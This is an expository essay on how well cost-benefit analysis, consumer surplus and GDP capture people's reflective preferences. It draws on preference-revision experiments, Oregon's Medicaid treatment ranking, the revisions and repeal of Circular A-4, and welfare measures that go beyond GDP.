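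When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised a choice, students answered 46% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. In the latter cases, students may have formed a preference during the experiment rather than discovered one. If so, different questions might have led them to a different preference. Students who kept conflicting answers most often said that the two situations differed enough to justify them.

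One kind of conflict did not become rarer. Some students took different risks after turning down a safe investment than when nobody had offered them one, and the rate of these conflicts was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Expected utility treats the rejected investment as irrelevant, but a person might reasonably mind losing a gamble more when she could have had a sure thing. The researchers tested one model based on this idea, but it did not fit, since about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

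The averages changed much less than the individual answers. The researchers estimated that random error in students' choices fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in how much risk students were willing to take, though that estimate was imprecise. A pension regulator who needed only the average attitude to risk might learn almost as much from the first answers as from the revised ones, but a financial adviser would do better to let each client reconsider.

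### Dividing other people's money

Ben's view of the bus lane is suspect because he gains from repainting it. Experimenters can remove this kind of bias by asking people to divide money between strangers. Economists call the person dividing the money an impartial spectator, a phrase from Adam Smith.

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden recruited spectators from the general population, about 1,000 in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided the pay of two real people who had done the same online work. One was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move money from the first to the second.

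The researchers varied the reason for the inequality and the cost of reducing it. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided which worker would get the $6, and others that the more productive worker would get it. A third group also learned of a lottery, but each dollar they gave to the unlucky worker took two dollars from the lucky one, so making the workers equal reduced the total from $6 to $4.

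| | Lucky worker | Unlucky worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Give $1 | $4 | $1 | $5 |
| Give $2 | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Give $3 | $0 | $3 | $3 |

None of the transfers in the table passes the compensation test, because the unlucky worker always gains half of what the lucky one loses. Accounting for the falling marginal utility of income does not change this result. If both workers live on about $20,000 a year, an extra dollar is worth almost the same to each, so the sum of logarithmic welfare is also highest when the $6 stays where it is. A spectator who equalises the payments gives up a third of the money for something neither metric includes.

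Many spectators were willing to do this. Introducing the cost changed how much inequality people accepted much less than telling them that the $6 went to the more productive worker. Americans and Norwegians differed mainly in what they thought was fair, and the study found no significant difference in how much they cared about the total. When luck decided the payments and moving money was free, about 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians left the unlucky worker with nothing. When productivity decided the payments, about 15% of Americans and 35% of Norwegians still made the workers equal.

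*Fairness Across the World*, by Almås, Cappelen, Tungodden and Erik Sørensen, later extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of an inequality again mattered more than the cost of reducing it, but views of fairness varied widely. People in Western countries were the most likely to think that people should keep what they earn by merit but not what they gain by luck. Elsewhere, many people accepted inequality whatever its source, or rejected it even when one worker had done more.

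Showing spectators two workers' pay and giving them a way to change it suggests that they should, which could make them look more egalitarian than they are. This is less of a problem for comparisons between groups. All the groups received the same suggestion, so it does not explain why merit had a larger effect than cost. The stakes may also matter, since someone who gives up $2 of a stranger's money for fairness might not give up a third of a country's income.

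The spectators had no stake in the result, which is one condition for a considered judgment, but they had little time and heard no arguments. Their choices are evidence of what people think when self-interest doesn't affect them, but don't show whether an American and a Norwegian would still disagree after a month of discussion. If they would, a single formula for weighing equality against the total could not match the reflective views of both countries.

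### Leaving social media alone or with everyone else

Economists can estimate the value of a free product by asking how much they would have to pay a user to give it up. The sum of these amounts is the consumer surplus, the total benefit to users beyond what they pay, and it is large for social media.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how the students would value deactivating everyone's accounts, including their own. The students had reason to answer truthfully because their choices might be carried out.

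On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the platform by themselves but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Comparing three situations shows that these answers are consistent. Let a month in which nobody on campus uses the platform have a value of zero.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| The student and everyone else use it | −$28 | −$10 |
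| Everyone except the student uses it | −$87 | −$57 |
| Ordinary surplus (second row minus third) | +$59 | +$47 |

A TikTok user is $28 worse off than she would be if the platform did not exist. If she left by herself, she would miss the jokes and plans her friends share there and be another $59 worse off, so it makes sense for her to stay. An analyst who uses her choice to measure TikTok's benefit records a gain of $59, because he compares her present life with one in which only she has left.

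For 100 such users, the analyst's total is $5,900. Each $59 applies only if the other 99 keep using the platform, so the sum does not describe what would happen if all 100 stopped. Together, the users are $2,800 worse off than if they had all stopped. The total also leaves out people who never joined. In the experiment, students without an account would have paid $67 on average for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

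The students could hold both valuations at once without changing their minds between the two questions, and might still hold both after any amount of reflection. The valuations differ because no student can buy a campus without TikTok. This is a more serious problem for consumer surplus as a welfare measure than an experiment in which people correct a mistake, because the total would still be wrong if users were better informed.

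Demand effects, where participants say what they think researchers want to hear, could have inflated the second set of answers. College students know that adults worry about social media, and a question about everyone leaving may remind them of its drawbacks. Some may have wanted to protect their friends from the platform rather than themselves. The possibility of real payments makes insincere answers less likely, though a student may have doubted that researchers could get everyone on a campus off TikTok. The figures are averages, and many students preferred to keep the platforms.

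People can learn what they think of a product by living without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user had wanted about $100 to do this. Compared with the control group, those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, spent more time with friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

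After the month, the people who had left used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, and the price they asked for leaving again was up to 14% lower. The experience had brought their valuations closer to their well-being scores, but only part of the way. Even if the full 14% drop applied to the median user, she would still want $86 to leave Facebook, although leaving had made people like her slightly happier. She may value the news or the contact with distant relatives for reasons that a happiness question doesn't measure, or a month may have been too short to change a habit.

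Participants knew they were in a study of Facebook, and those who left might have reported feeling better because they expected to. Their lower use afterward is harder to explain by expectation, since nobody was still paying them to stay away. Both the well-being scores and the valuations apply to people leaving while most of their friends stayed, so they can't show how the same users would have felt if everyone had left.

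Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that recorded their screen time, and let a randomly chosen part of the group use it to set daily limits on other apps. Nobody received money for setting a limit. Over 12 weeks, people with this option spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the apps in the study, mostly social media, than people without it. The researchers also used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

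Someone who sets a limit on her phone use on Monday and wants to break it on Tuesday has revealed two preferences. Consumer surplus counts Tuesday's preference, because she acts on it when no limit is available. Monday's looks more like one of Frankfurt's second-order desires. By supplying the tool for setting limits, the researchers did suggest that people might want it. But a participant who only wanted to please them could have set generous limits, and she probably would not have cut her phone use for three months just to be polite.

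### Four days of discussion

Everyone in these experiments reconsidered alone, whereas participants in a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, discuss the issues with one another. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together with balanced briefing papers and access to experts, and then ask them the same questions again.

*America in One Room* took place near Dallas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in moderated small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group answered the same surveys as the participants but did not attend.

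Some opinions changed a great deal. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from 62% to 21%. Both parties tended to move towards the centre on the issues that had divided them most. The control group changed much less, so events in the news do not explain these changes.

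The organisers chose the questions, briefing papers and experts, and each choice could have steered people. But if the materials had simply favoured one party, voters from both parties would probably have moved in the same political direction. It is harder to rule out that people softened their views because disagreeing had become uncomfortable after four days of being courteous to strangers. Participants filled in the final questionnaire privately, which reduces this pressure but does not remove the feeling that a reasonable person should have changed their views.

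Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants again about a year later. The participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they reported voting, which the researchers attributed to greater engagement with politics. The weekend therefore had a lasting effect, but some of the particular opinions may still have faded, in which case people endorsed them only temporarily at best.

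Discussion can also change the valuations that go into a cost-benefit analysis. In deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. An analyst who surveyed the customers beforehand would have underestimated what they were willing to pay after hearing the arguments. Some of the increase may reflect what customers came to want for themselves, and the rest may reflect what they thought all customers ought to do together. A customer who wanted everyone to contribute would not have gotten what she wanted by paying more on her own.

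## Policy record: cost-benefit analysis and Oregon's ranking of treatments

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, a government that ranks options by a metric has to act on the ranking or explain why it won't. Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost and benefit in 1990 and soon abandoned the list. U.S. federal agencies have added up the benefits and costs of regulations for decades, under guidance that changed in 2023 and changed back in 2025.

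### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Later that year a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor who led the state senate, argued that Oregon already rationed care by leaving many poor residents uninsured, and that it should ration openly instead. A law passed in 1989 aimed to extend Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line. To pay for this, the programme would cover only the treatments near the top of a ranked list, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund.

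A commission of health workers and members of the public divided medicine into more than 1,600 pairs, each made up of a condition and a treatment. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without each treatment. In a telephone survey, about 1,000 residents rated symptoms and disabilities on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

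priority score = cost / (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

A low score meant that the treatment cost little for the health it produced and belonged near the top. The physician David Hadorn discussed the following entries in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The first two scores are in the wrong order because of rounding in the inputs.

| Treatment | Cost | Improvement | Years | Score | Rank |
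|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental caps for an exposed or nearly exposed nerve | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 | 372 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 | 376 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 | 377 |

Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can both be fatal. Dental caps ranked just above surgery for either condition because they cost so little. For the price of one appendix operation, the state could cap about 151 teeth. Each cap was worth 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 years of healthy life, so 151 caps were worth 48 years, slightly more than the operation's 47.

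Critics ridiculed the list, and the commissioners also found it counterintuitive. The commissioners replaced the formula with 17 broad categories of care. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked treatments within each category using data on outcomes, then moved items by hand when a position seemed unreasonable.

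The plan needed federal approval, which the George H. W. Bush administration refused in 1992. It objected that the quality-of-life ratings could discriminate against people with disabilities, because people who have never had a disability often rate living with one as worse than disabled people do. Oregon removed the ratings, the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in 1993, and the programme began the next year.

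### Bad data or a duty to rescue

David Eddy, a doctor and expert on medical decisions, thought the first list failed mainly because of how the commission carried out the analysis. In *Oregon's Methods* (1991), he criticised its broad categories and unreliable estimates of cost and benefit. He also pointed out that people were comparing one patient with another, while the formula compares what the same money could do for many patients.

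The ranking of dental caps depends heavily on one input, the amount a cap improves quality of life. If that improvement were 0.02 instead of 0.08, the score for caps would rise from $119 to $476 and they would rank far below the operations. The original figure implies that sparing 12.5 people a bad tooth for a year is as good as giving one person an extra year of life. The survey respondents had rated how bad various conditions would be, but they had not agreed to any such trade-off between toothaches and death.

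Hadorn thought better data would not have made the list acceptable. He appealed to the rule of rescue, a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen introduced in 1986 for the sense that we must save an identifiable person from avoidable death even at great expense. Someone who feels this duty may rank the appendix operation first while accepting every number in the table.

Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) found some support for Hadorn in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices*. They asked people to rate health conditions and to say how many cures of a lesser condition would be as good as saving a life. People's answers to the second question gave saving lives much more importance than their ratings implied. This makes it hard to separate the two explanations. An analyst could treat the ratings as bad data and replace them with answers to the second question, but the new formula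 would then partly reflect the duty that Hadorn said the old one left out.

Another study by Ubel and colleagues that year, *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*, tested whether people would give up lives for fairness. Respondents chose whether a health programme should give everyone a cheap cancer test, preventing 1,000 deaths, or give half the population a better test, preventing 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision-making. The experts had presumably thought about such trade-offs for years, so these answers suggest that unfamiliarity is not the only reason people reject the option that saves the most lives. But later experiments found less support for the cheap test when it could not reach everyone either, which suggests that many people cared more about covering everyone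 than about equality as such.

The rule of rescue combines a concern for people in mortal danger with a concern for people we can identify. Only the concern about danger explains the reaction to Oregon's list, because nobody knew which residents would get appendicitis. Coby Howard's case involved both concerns. His name and photograph were in the news, while nobody could identify the babies who might die without better prenatal care.

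Favouring identifiable people is harder to defend on reflection than giving priority to people in mortal danger. If $1 million can pay for either a transplant that saves one named child or prenatal care that saves five babies, choosing the transplant means that four more children die. The five families will be just as bereaved, even if they never learn that the money could have helped. Someone might still endorse the transplant because publicly abandoning a person damages a community. Priority for people in mortal danger does not depend on whether they can be identified, and Oregon could build it into a general ranking, as it did with its categories.

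### How a federal agency puts a value on preventing deaths

Federal analysts also compare deaths with smaller harms, but they convert both into money. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is considering whether to require filters on power stations. Its analysts forecast emissions with and without the filters, model how the difference would affect the air people breathe, and use health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the filters would prevent.

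Agencies price deaths using the value of a statistical life. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains the calculation. If people would pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Most American estimates come from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and some agencies use a value of about $12 million.

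In an imaginary case, the filters prevent 100 deaths a year, worth $1.2 billion at $12 million per death, and 50,000 lost days of work, worth $10 million at $200 a day. If the filters cost $900 million a year, the net benefit is $310 million. At $8 million per death, there would be a net loss of $90 million.

The value of a statistical life reflects choices about small risks. A worker who accepts $1,200 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying would probably refuse $12 million to die for certain. She may also have misjudged the risk or had no safer job available, in which case her wage is poor evidence of what she would accept on reflection.

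Richer people pay more to avoid danger, but agencies normally depart from willingness to pay by using the same value for Americans of every income. Administrations of both parties have kept this practice.

The EPA was less consistent about age. In 2002 it published an alternative estimate for an air pollution bill that valued preventing the death of someone over 70 at 37% less than that of a younger adult. Older people and their advocates protested against the "senior death discount", and in 2003 the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it. The protest showed that a lower value for older people was politically unacceptable, regardless of whether people's behaviour supported it. It doesn't show what people would conclude after reflection, since many also think that a single donated heart should go to a young patient before an old one.

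### Two versions of Circular A-4

The main guidance for these calculations is *Circular A-4*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and first revised in 2023. The two versions differed most in how they treated income and the future.

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main discount rates | 3% and 7% a year | 2% a year, with lower rates for the distant future |
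| Present value of $1,000 of benefits in 50 years | $228 at 3%, $34 at 7% | $372 |
| Differences in income | describe who gains and loses separately | agencies may also weight gains and losses by income |
| $1 to a household on half the median income | counts as $1 | counts as $2.64 if the agency uses weights |
| Value of a statistical life | same at every income | same at every income, with no further weighting |

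The weights in the 2023 version follow the formula

weight = (median income of the group / median income of the country)^−1.4

A household on half the median income gets a weight of 0.5^−1.4, or about 2.64, and one on twice the median gets 0.38. The exponent reflects OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The value falls a little faster than under the logarithmic assumption, which would give weights of 2 and 0.5.

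Suppose a rule gives $60 million in benefits to households with half the median income and imposes $100 million in costs on households with twice the median. Without weights, the rule has a net loss of $40 million. With weights, the benefits count as $158 million and the costs as $38 million, so the rule passes by $120 million. A rule that gave the richer group $100 million and cost the poorer group $60 million, for instance by making cheap appliances more expensive, would fail under the same weights.

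The 2023 text argued that an ordinary total also uses weights, because it counts a dollar the same for everyone. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) similarly defends weights as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare. This is a strong argument that the ordinary total involves ethical judgments, but it doesn't show that 1.4 is the right exponent.

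Many specialists opposed the weights anyway, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, argued that science offers no basis for comparing welfare between people and that weights would hide ethical choices inside a number. She also argued that a struggling family would rather have money for food and shoes than cleaner air. This last argument is a good reason to give poor families cash when a government can, but it is a weaker objection to the formula, which weights what a family would pay for cleaner air and doesn't assume that a poor family wants it more than a rich one does.

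In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft, supported estimating who gains and who loses, but wanted analysts to report this beside the ordinary total and leave the weighting to politicians. An official reflecting on a decision would probably learn more from the separate figures than from one weighted total. But agencies rarely produced such figures when the guidance only asked them to describe the effects. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost benefit analysis guidelines correctly focuses on accounting*, Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 189 analyses published between 2003 and 2021 and found two that calculated net benefits for a particular social group.

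OMB did not apply the weights to deaths. It reasoned that if people's willingness to pay for safety rises by 1.4% for each 1% rise in income, using one value for everybody already has the same effect as weighting. Critics replied that the evidence does not show such a steep rise. If the true figure were 0.6%, applying the weights consistently would make preventing a death worth 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median. The equal value is easier to defend as a commitment to treating lives equally than as a result of the formula.

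The discount rate raises a similar problem. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, explain that OMB based the 2% rate on 30 years of inflation-adjusted returns on government bonds. Dudley and Cordes objected that central bank policy had held interest rates down for part of that time, and Cordes suggested a main rate of 3%. A bond's return shows what lenders require to wait for their own money, but it offers little guidance on how much they should care about people alive in a century, which is a question for ethical reflection. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the 2023 version gradually lowered the rate for such distant effects, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172.

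The two parts of the revision can be made consistent. If future people are richer, the formula for weights implies that an extra dollar will do them less good. If there is no other reason to discount their welfare, income growth of about 1.4% a year would justify a discount rate of 1.4 × 1.4%, or roughly 2%. Faster growth would justify a higher rate.

### The return to the 2003 text

The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) instructed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, so agencies had less than a year to use it. In April, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, rescinded the new companion guidance on federal spending and restored the 1992 version.

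Dudley had warned that guidance that seemed designed to favour one administration's policies would not last. The Center for Progressive Reform criticised the repeal, pointing out that the 2023 revision had gone through public comment and peer review while the repeal had gone through neither. Neither public comment nor peer review amounts to asking the public what it would endorse, though peer review did require OMB to face informed objections.

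The same executive order required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. It also required the total added cost of that year's new regulations, counting savings from repeals, to be well below zero. This cap did not count benefits. If an agency repealed a rule that cost firms $50 million a year and saved the public $500 million in medical bills, the repeal counted as a $50 million saving. Agencies still had to analyse benefits elsewhere, but the cap gave them a reason to concentrate on costs.

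In October 2025 the OMB office that reviews regulations issued another memo. According to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, it encouraged agencies to use cost-benefit analysis where possible but allowed considerations such as private liberty and market freedom to justify a repeal. People might well value liberty on reflection, and a total of costs and benefits can miss it. Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, worried more about the precedent. Earlier presidents had tried to respect the norm of weighing benefits against costs, and he thought a future president who favoured regulation would now have little reason to require detailed analysis of strict environmental rules.

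### Cleaner air without a price

The EPA went further on 12 January 2026. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines and similar machines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, which can cause heart and lung disease, and ozone. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) records the change. The rule weakened limits on fossil-fuel turbines (Michigan Public, 2026).

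The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further reductions are less certain. It also questioned whether analysts should count the benefits of cutting pollution below legal limits, or reductions in fine particles from rules aimed at other pollutants. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and would resume assigning money values to benefits once it had enough confidence in its models (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026).

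Zeldin's statement could be true, because an official can take a benefit seriously without putting a dollar value on it. But leaving out the dollar value of fewer deaths from fine particles and ozone makes the total much less informative. According to Resources for the Future, those reductions in deaths have supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and produce net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

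Uncertainty about a rule's benefits is a reason to report them as a range. If the benefits could be from $1 billion to $5 billion and the costs are $500 million, the rule is worth adopting at either end of the range, but an analysis that puts a dollar value only on the costs shows a $500 million loss. Resources for the Future adds that the EPA had published ranges for decades, and that expert reviews had found no safe threshold for fine particles. It also found that the turbine analysis discussed the uncertainty in costs in only six lines and still reported the costs in dollars.

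The EPA's stated objection was to the evidence, and it held the evidence for benefits to a stricter standard than the evidence for costs. It didn't argue that people care less about early deaths than the old estimates implied, so the case is a poor example of a government rejecting a total because it conflicts with people's considered values.

### Net benefit in an official's reflective equilibrium

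Few defenders of cost-benefit analysis want officials always to follow its estimate of net benefit. Dudley, who once ran the office that reviews regulations, holds that the analysis should inform decisions without determining them. A more precise version of this idea would treat the estimate as one input to an official's reflective equilibrium. If the estimate conflicted with her judgment about a particular rule, she could revise either that judgment or the principle that rules should be judged by net benefit.

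Sometimes she should revise the judgment. Suppose that after a train crash she wants to spend $50 million on rail alarms that would prevent two deaths, when road barriers for the same price would prevent ten. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people overestimate dangers they can easily call to mind, and that adding up the consequences helps correct this. If her preference for the alarms disappears when she sees the figures, she probably wouldn't have endorsed it on reflection.

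At other times a person should revise the principle after seeing what it implies. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000) that the standard takes people's aims as given, although people often discover what they want while considering their options. Oregon's commissioners seem to have learned this way. They started with a formula, saw that it ranked dental caps beside appendix operations, and adopted categories that gave priority to saving lives.

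The categories were a general principle that others could examine and apply to new treatments. The commissioners' later manual adjustments are harder to assess. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the revised list with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found no clear relationship. The commissioners may have been carefully weighing other values, or they may have largely stopped considering cost.

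An official can also describe any decision to ignore an inconvenient total as a considered judgment. That description is more believable when the objection to the total survives better data and changes of government. An objection based on bad data should disappear when the data improve, while one based on values should remain. Oregon changed its method and its data together, so its record can't show which objection was right. An objection that comes and goes with the party in power is more likely to be political. The income weights lasted only as long as the administration that introduced them, so their history is weak evidence of whether the public would endorse them or their removal. Agencies have used one value of life for rich and poor through many changes of government, which is better evidence of a settled view, at least among officials.

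The public may still disagree with an official who reflects carefully and honestly. Oregon tried to reduce this risk by holding 47 community meetings about what residents valued in health care. About 1,000 people came, but most worked in health care, and few were on Medicaid, the program whose coverage the list would determine.

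## National statistics: GDP compared with broader measures of welfare

Agencies use cost-benefit analysis to judge individual rules and projects, but most governments look first at gross domestic product (GDP) to judge how a whole country is doing. Nobody can compare GDP directly with what a nation would endorse on reflection, but economists can check whether it moves with things most people say they want, such as long lives, free time and clean air.

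### What GDP counts and omits

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, as Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* explains. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. If a baker turns 40p of flour into a £2 loaf, GDP rises by £2, not £2.40. Statisticians value most public services, such as police patrols, at what they cost to provide because they have no market price.

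GDP leaves out most unpaid work. If Ben paid a carer £100 a week to look after his father, GDP would include the fee, but if he gave up some of his paid delivery work to do it himself, GDP would fall. GDP also includes spending that only repairs damage, such as cleaning up after a flood, and statisticians do not subtract the forests or oil that a country uses up.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) adds two newer problems. GDP misses much of the value of free digital services because it mostly counts market transactions, and multinationals can book profits in countries where they do little of the work. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals moved patents and other assets there, with no comparable gain for Irish households.

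Counting what GDP omits can raise measured growth. Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, cite figures showing that British output per hour grew by 7.2% between 2005 and 2018. Counting unpaid work at home raises that growth to 8.7%, and also counting the fall in climate damage from British emissions raises it to 9.9%.

Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that his figures did not show who received the income, or how hard and unpleasant it was to earn. A nation's welfare could "therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", he warned, as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. *Counting What Counts* quotes the warning without the words "as defined above", which makes it sound more general than it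 was. Kuznets was describing gaps in a particular definition, and later economists have tried to fill both.

### Four ingredients in one number

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010; final version 2016), Jones and Klenow build a welfare measure from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine someone who will spend his whole life in one country without knowing which resident he will be, so he may be rich or poor and may die young. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make him indifferent between living in the United States, with its working hours, inequality and death rates, and living in another country. This fraction, λ, is the other country's consumption-equivalent welfare.

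In a simplified version, a year's welfare is a constant, plus the logarithm of consumption, plus a term v(ℓ) for leisure. Let c be a country's average consumption, σ the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption among its residents, e its life expectancy, and u the welfare that a random resident expects from a year of life there. Then

log λ = log(c/c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²) + u × (e − e_US)/e_US

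The inequality term follows from the falling marginal utility of income. Someone whose welfare is logarithmic in consumption, and who faced the American spread of consumption, would accept a guaranteed amount about 14% below the average instead. With the narrower French spread, the guaranteed amount would be only about 8% below the average. The table compares the two countries in the mid-2000s.

| | United States | France |
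|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 100 | 67 |
| Consumption per person, including government services (US = 100) | 100 | 60 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 77 | 80 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 |
| Standard deviation of log consumption | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare (US = 100) | 100 | 92 |

Based on consumption alone, France's welfare is 60 percent of the US level. The full calculation uses household surveys and adds roughly 10 percentage points each for France's lower mortality, lower inequality and greater leisure.

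In the 13 countries for which Jones and Klenow had detailed surveys, welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98, but the median gap between them was about 35%, so France's gap is fairly typical. Western Europe had 67% of American income and about 85% of American welfare. Most developing countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in income, because lives were shorter and consumption was more unequal. Low life expectancy alone reduced their welfare by 15% to 50%.

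Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, averaging 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%. Rising life expectancy accounted for more than a percentage point of growth nearly everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa. Living standards double in 24 years at 3% annual growth and in 36 years at 2%.

These figures depend on how much a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption, and this matters most for the poorest countries. Suppose a year is worth 1 unit in a poor country and 5 in the United States, on a scale where doubling consumption adds 0.69. People in the poor country live for 50 years instead of 80. If economists value the lost years at the poor country's own level, the shorter lives cut its score by 31%. If they instead ask how much more consumption its people would need to match American welfare, they value the years at the American level, and the cut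 is 95%. Jones and Klenow use the lower valuation as their main measure because it is conservative, though they concede that its results for very poor countries seem extreme. American regulators have avoided this kind of difference within their own country by putting the same value on preventing a death at every income.

Jones and Klenow call their imaginary person Rawls, but he follows Harsanyi's rule and gives no priority to the worst off. His tastes are the same wherever he lives, so the measure does not account for the possibility that French and American residents each prefer their own balance of work and leisure. It counts time spent on housework and care as leisure, and it omits illness, pollution, crime and political freedom. The 0.98 correlation is therefore between GDP and one carefully built formula, and it does not show whether people would endorse that formula.

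### Europe and the United States since 2010

*Societal wellbeing* (2026), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the United States and the European Union using a dashboard of 42 indicators combined into summary indices. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person rose by 25% in the United States and 17% in the EU. Over the same years, the report's index of current wellbeing rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 points in the EU.

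Brosio and Giovannini describe the European improvement as nearly eight times the American one. That ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the American figure, which is close to zero. If the American figure had been 0.6 instead of 1.2, the ratio would have doubled, although the gap between the two improvements would have barely changed. The points also depend on how the researchers scaled and combined the indicators, so they can't be compared with percentages of GDP. Enrico Giovannini helped to write the Joint Research Centre study and served on the UN expert group, so the article is not an independent assessment of either.

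*Societal wellbeing* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) also reports "equivalent income", which adjusts income for life expectancy and inequality. By this measure, the EU had overtaken the United States by 2022. The measure involves fewer choices than an index of 42 indicators, and the result fits Jones and Klenow's finding that health and equality narrow the gap. The pandemic had recently cut American life expectancy sharply, which may explain some of the timing.

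Benczur and colleagues also found that the United States was well ahead on resources for the future, such as capital and skills. Europeans may have been living better while investing less in these resources. Whether they would approve of that on reflection depends partly on how much they think they owe future generations.

### Why the correlation says little about a policy

A correlation of 0.98 means that differences in GDP account for about 96% of the variation in welfare between countries. The correlation is high partly because incomes vary so much. France is rich whether its score is 67 or 92, and India is far behind it either way. If economists compared only countries whose incomes varied one-fifth as much, and the part of welfare unrelated to income varied as before, the correlation would fall to 0.70.

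The 0.98 correlation between GDP and welfare across countries is not evidence that raising GDP will raise welfare. A law that made everyone work longer might raise consumption and GDP by 5%, while people would give up 8% of their consumption to have the lost time back. By Jones and Klenow's method, welfare would fall by about 3%. If every country passed this law, the correlation would still be 0.98, because each measure would have changed by the same proportion in every country.

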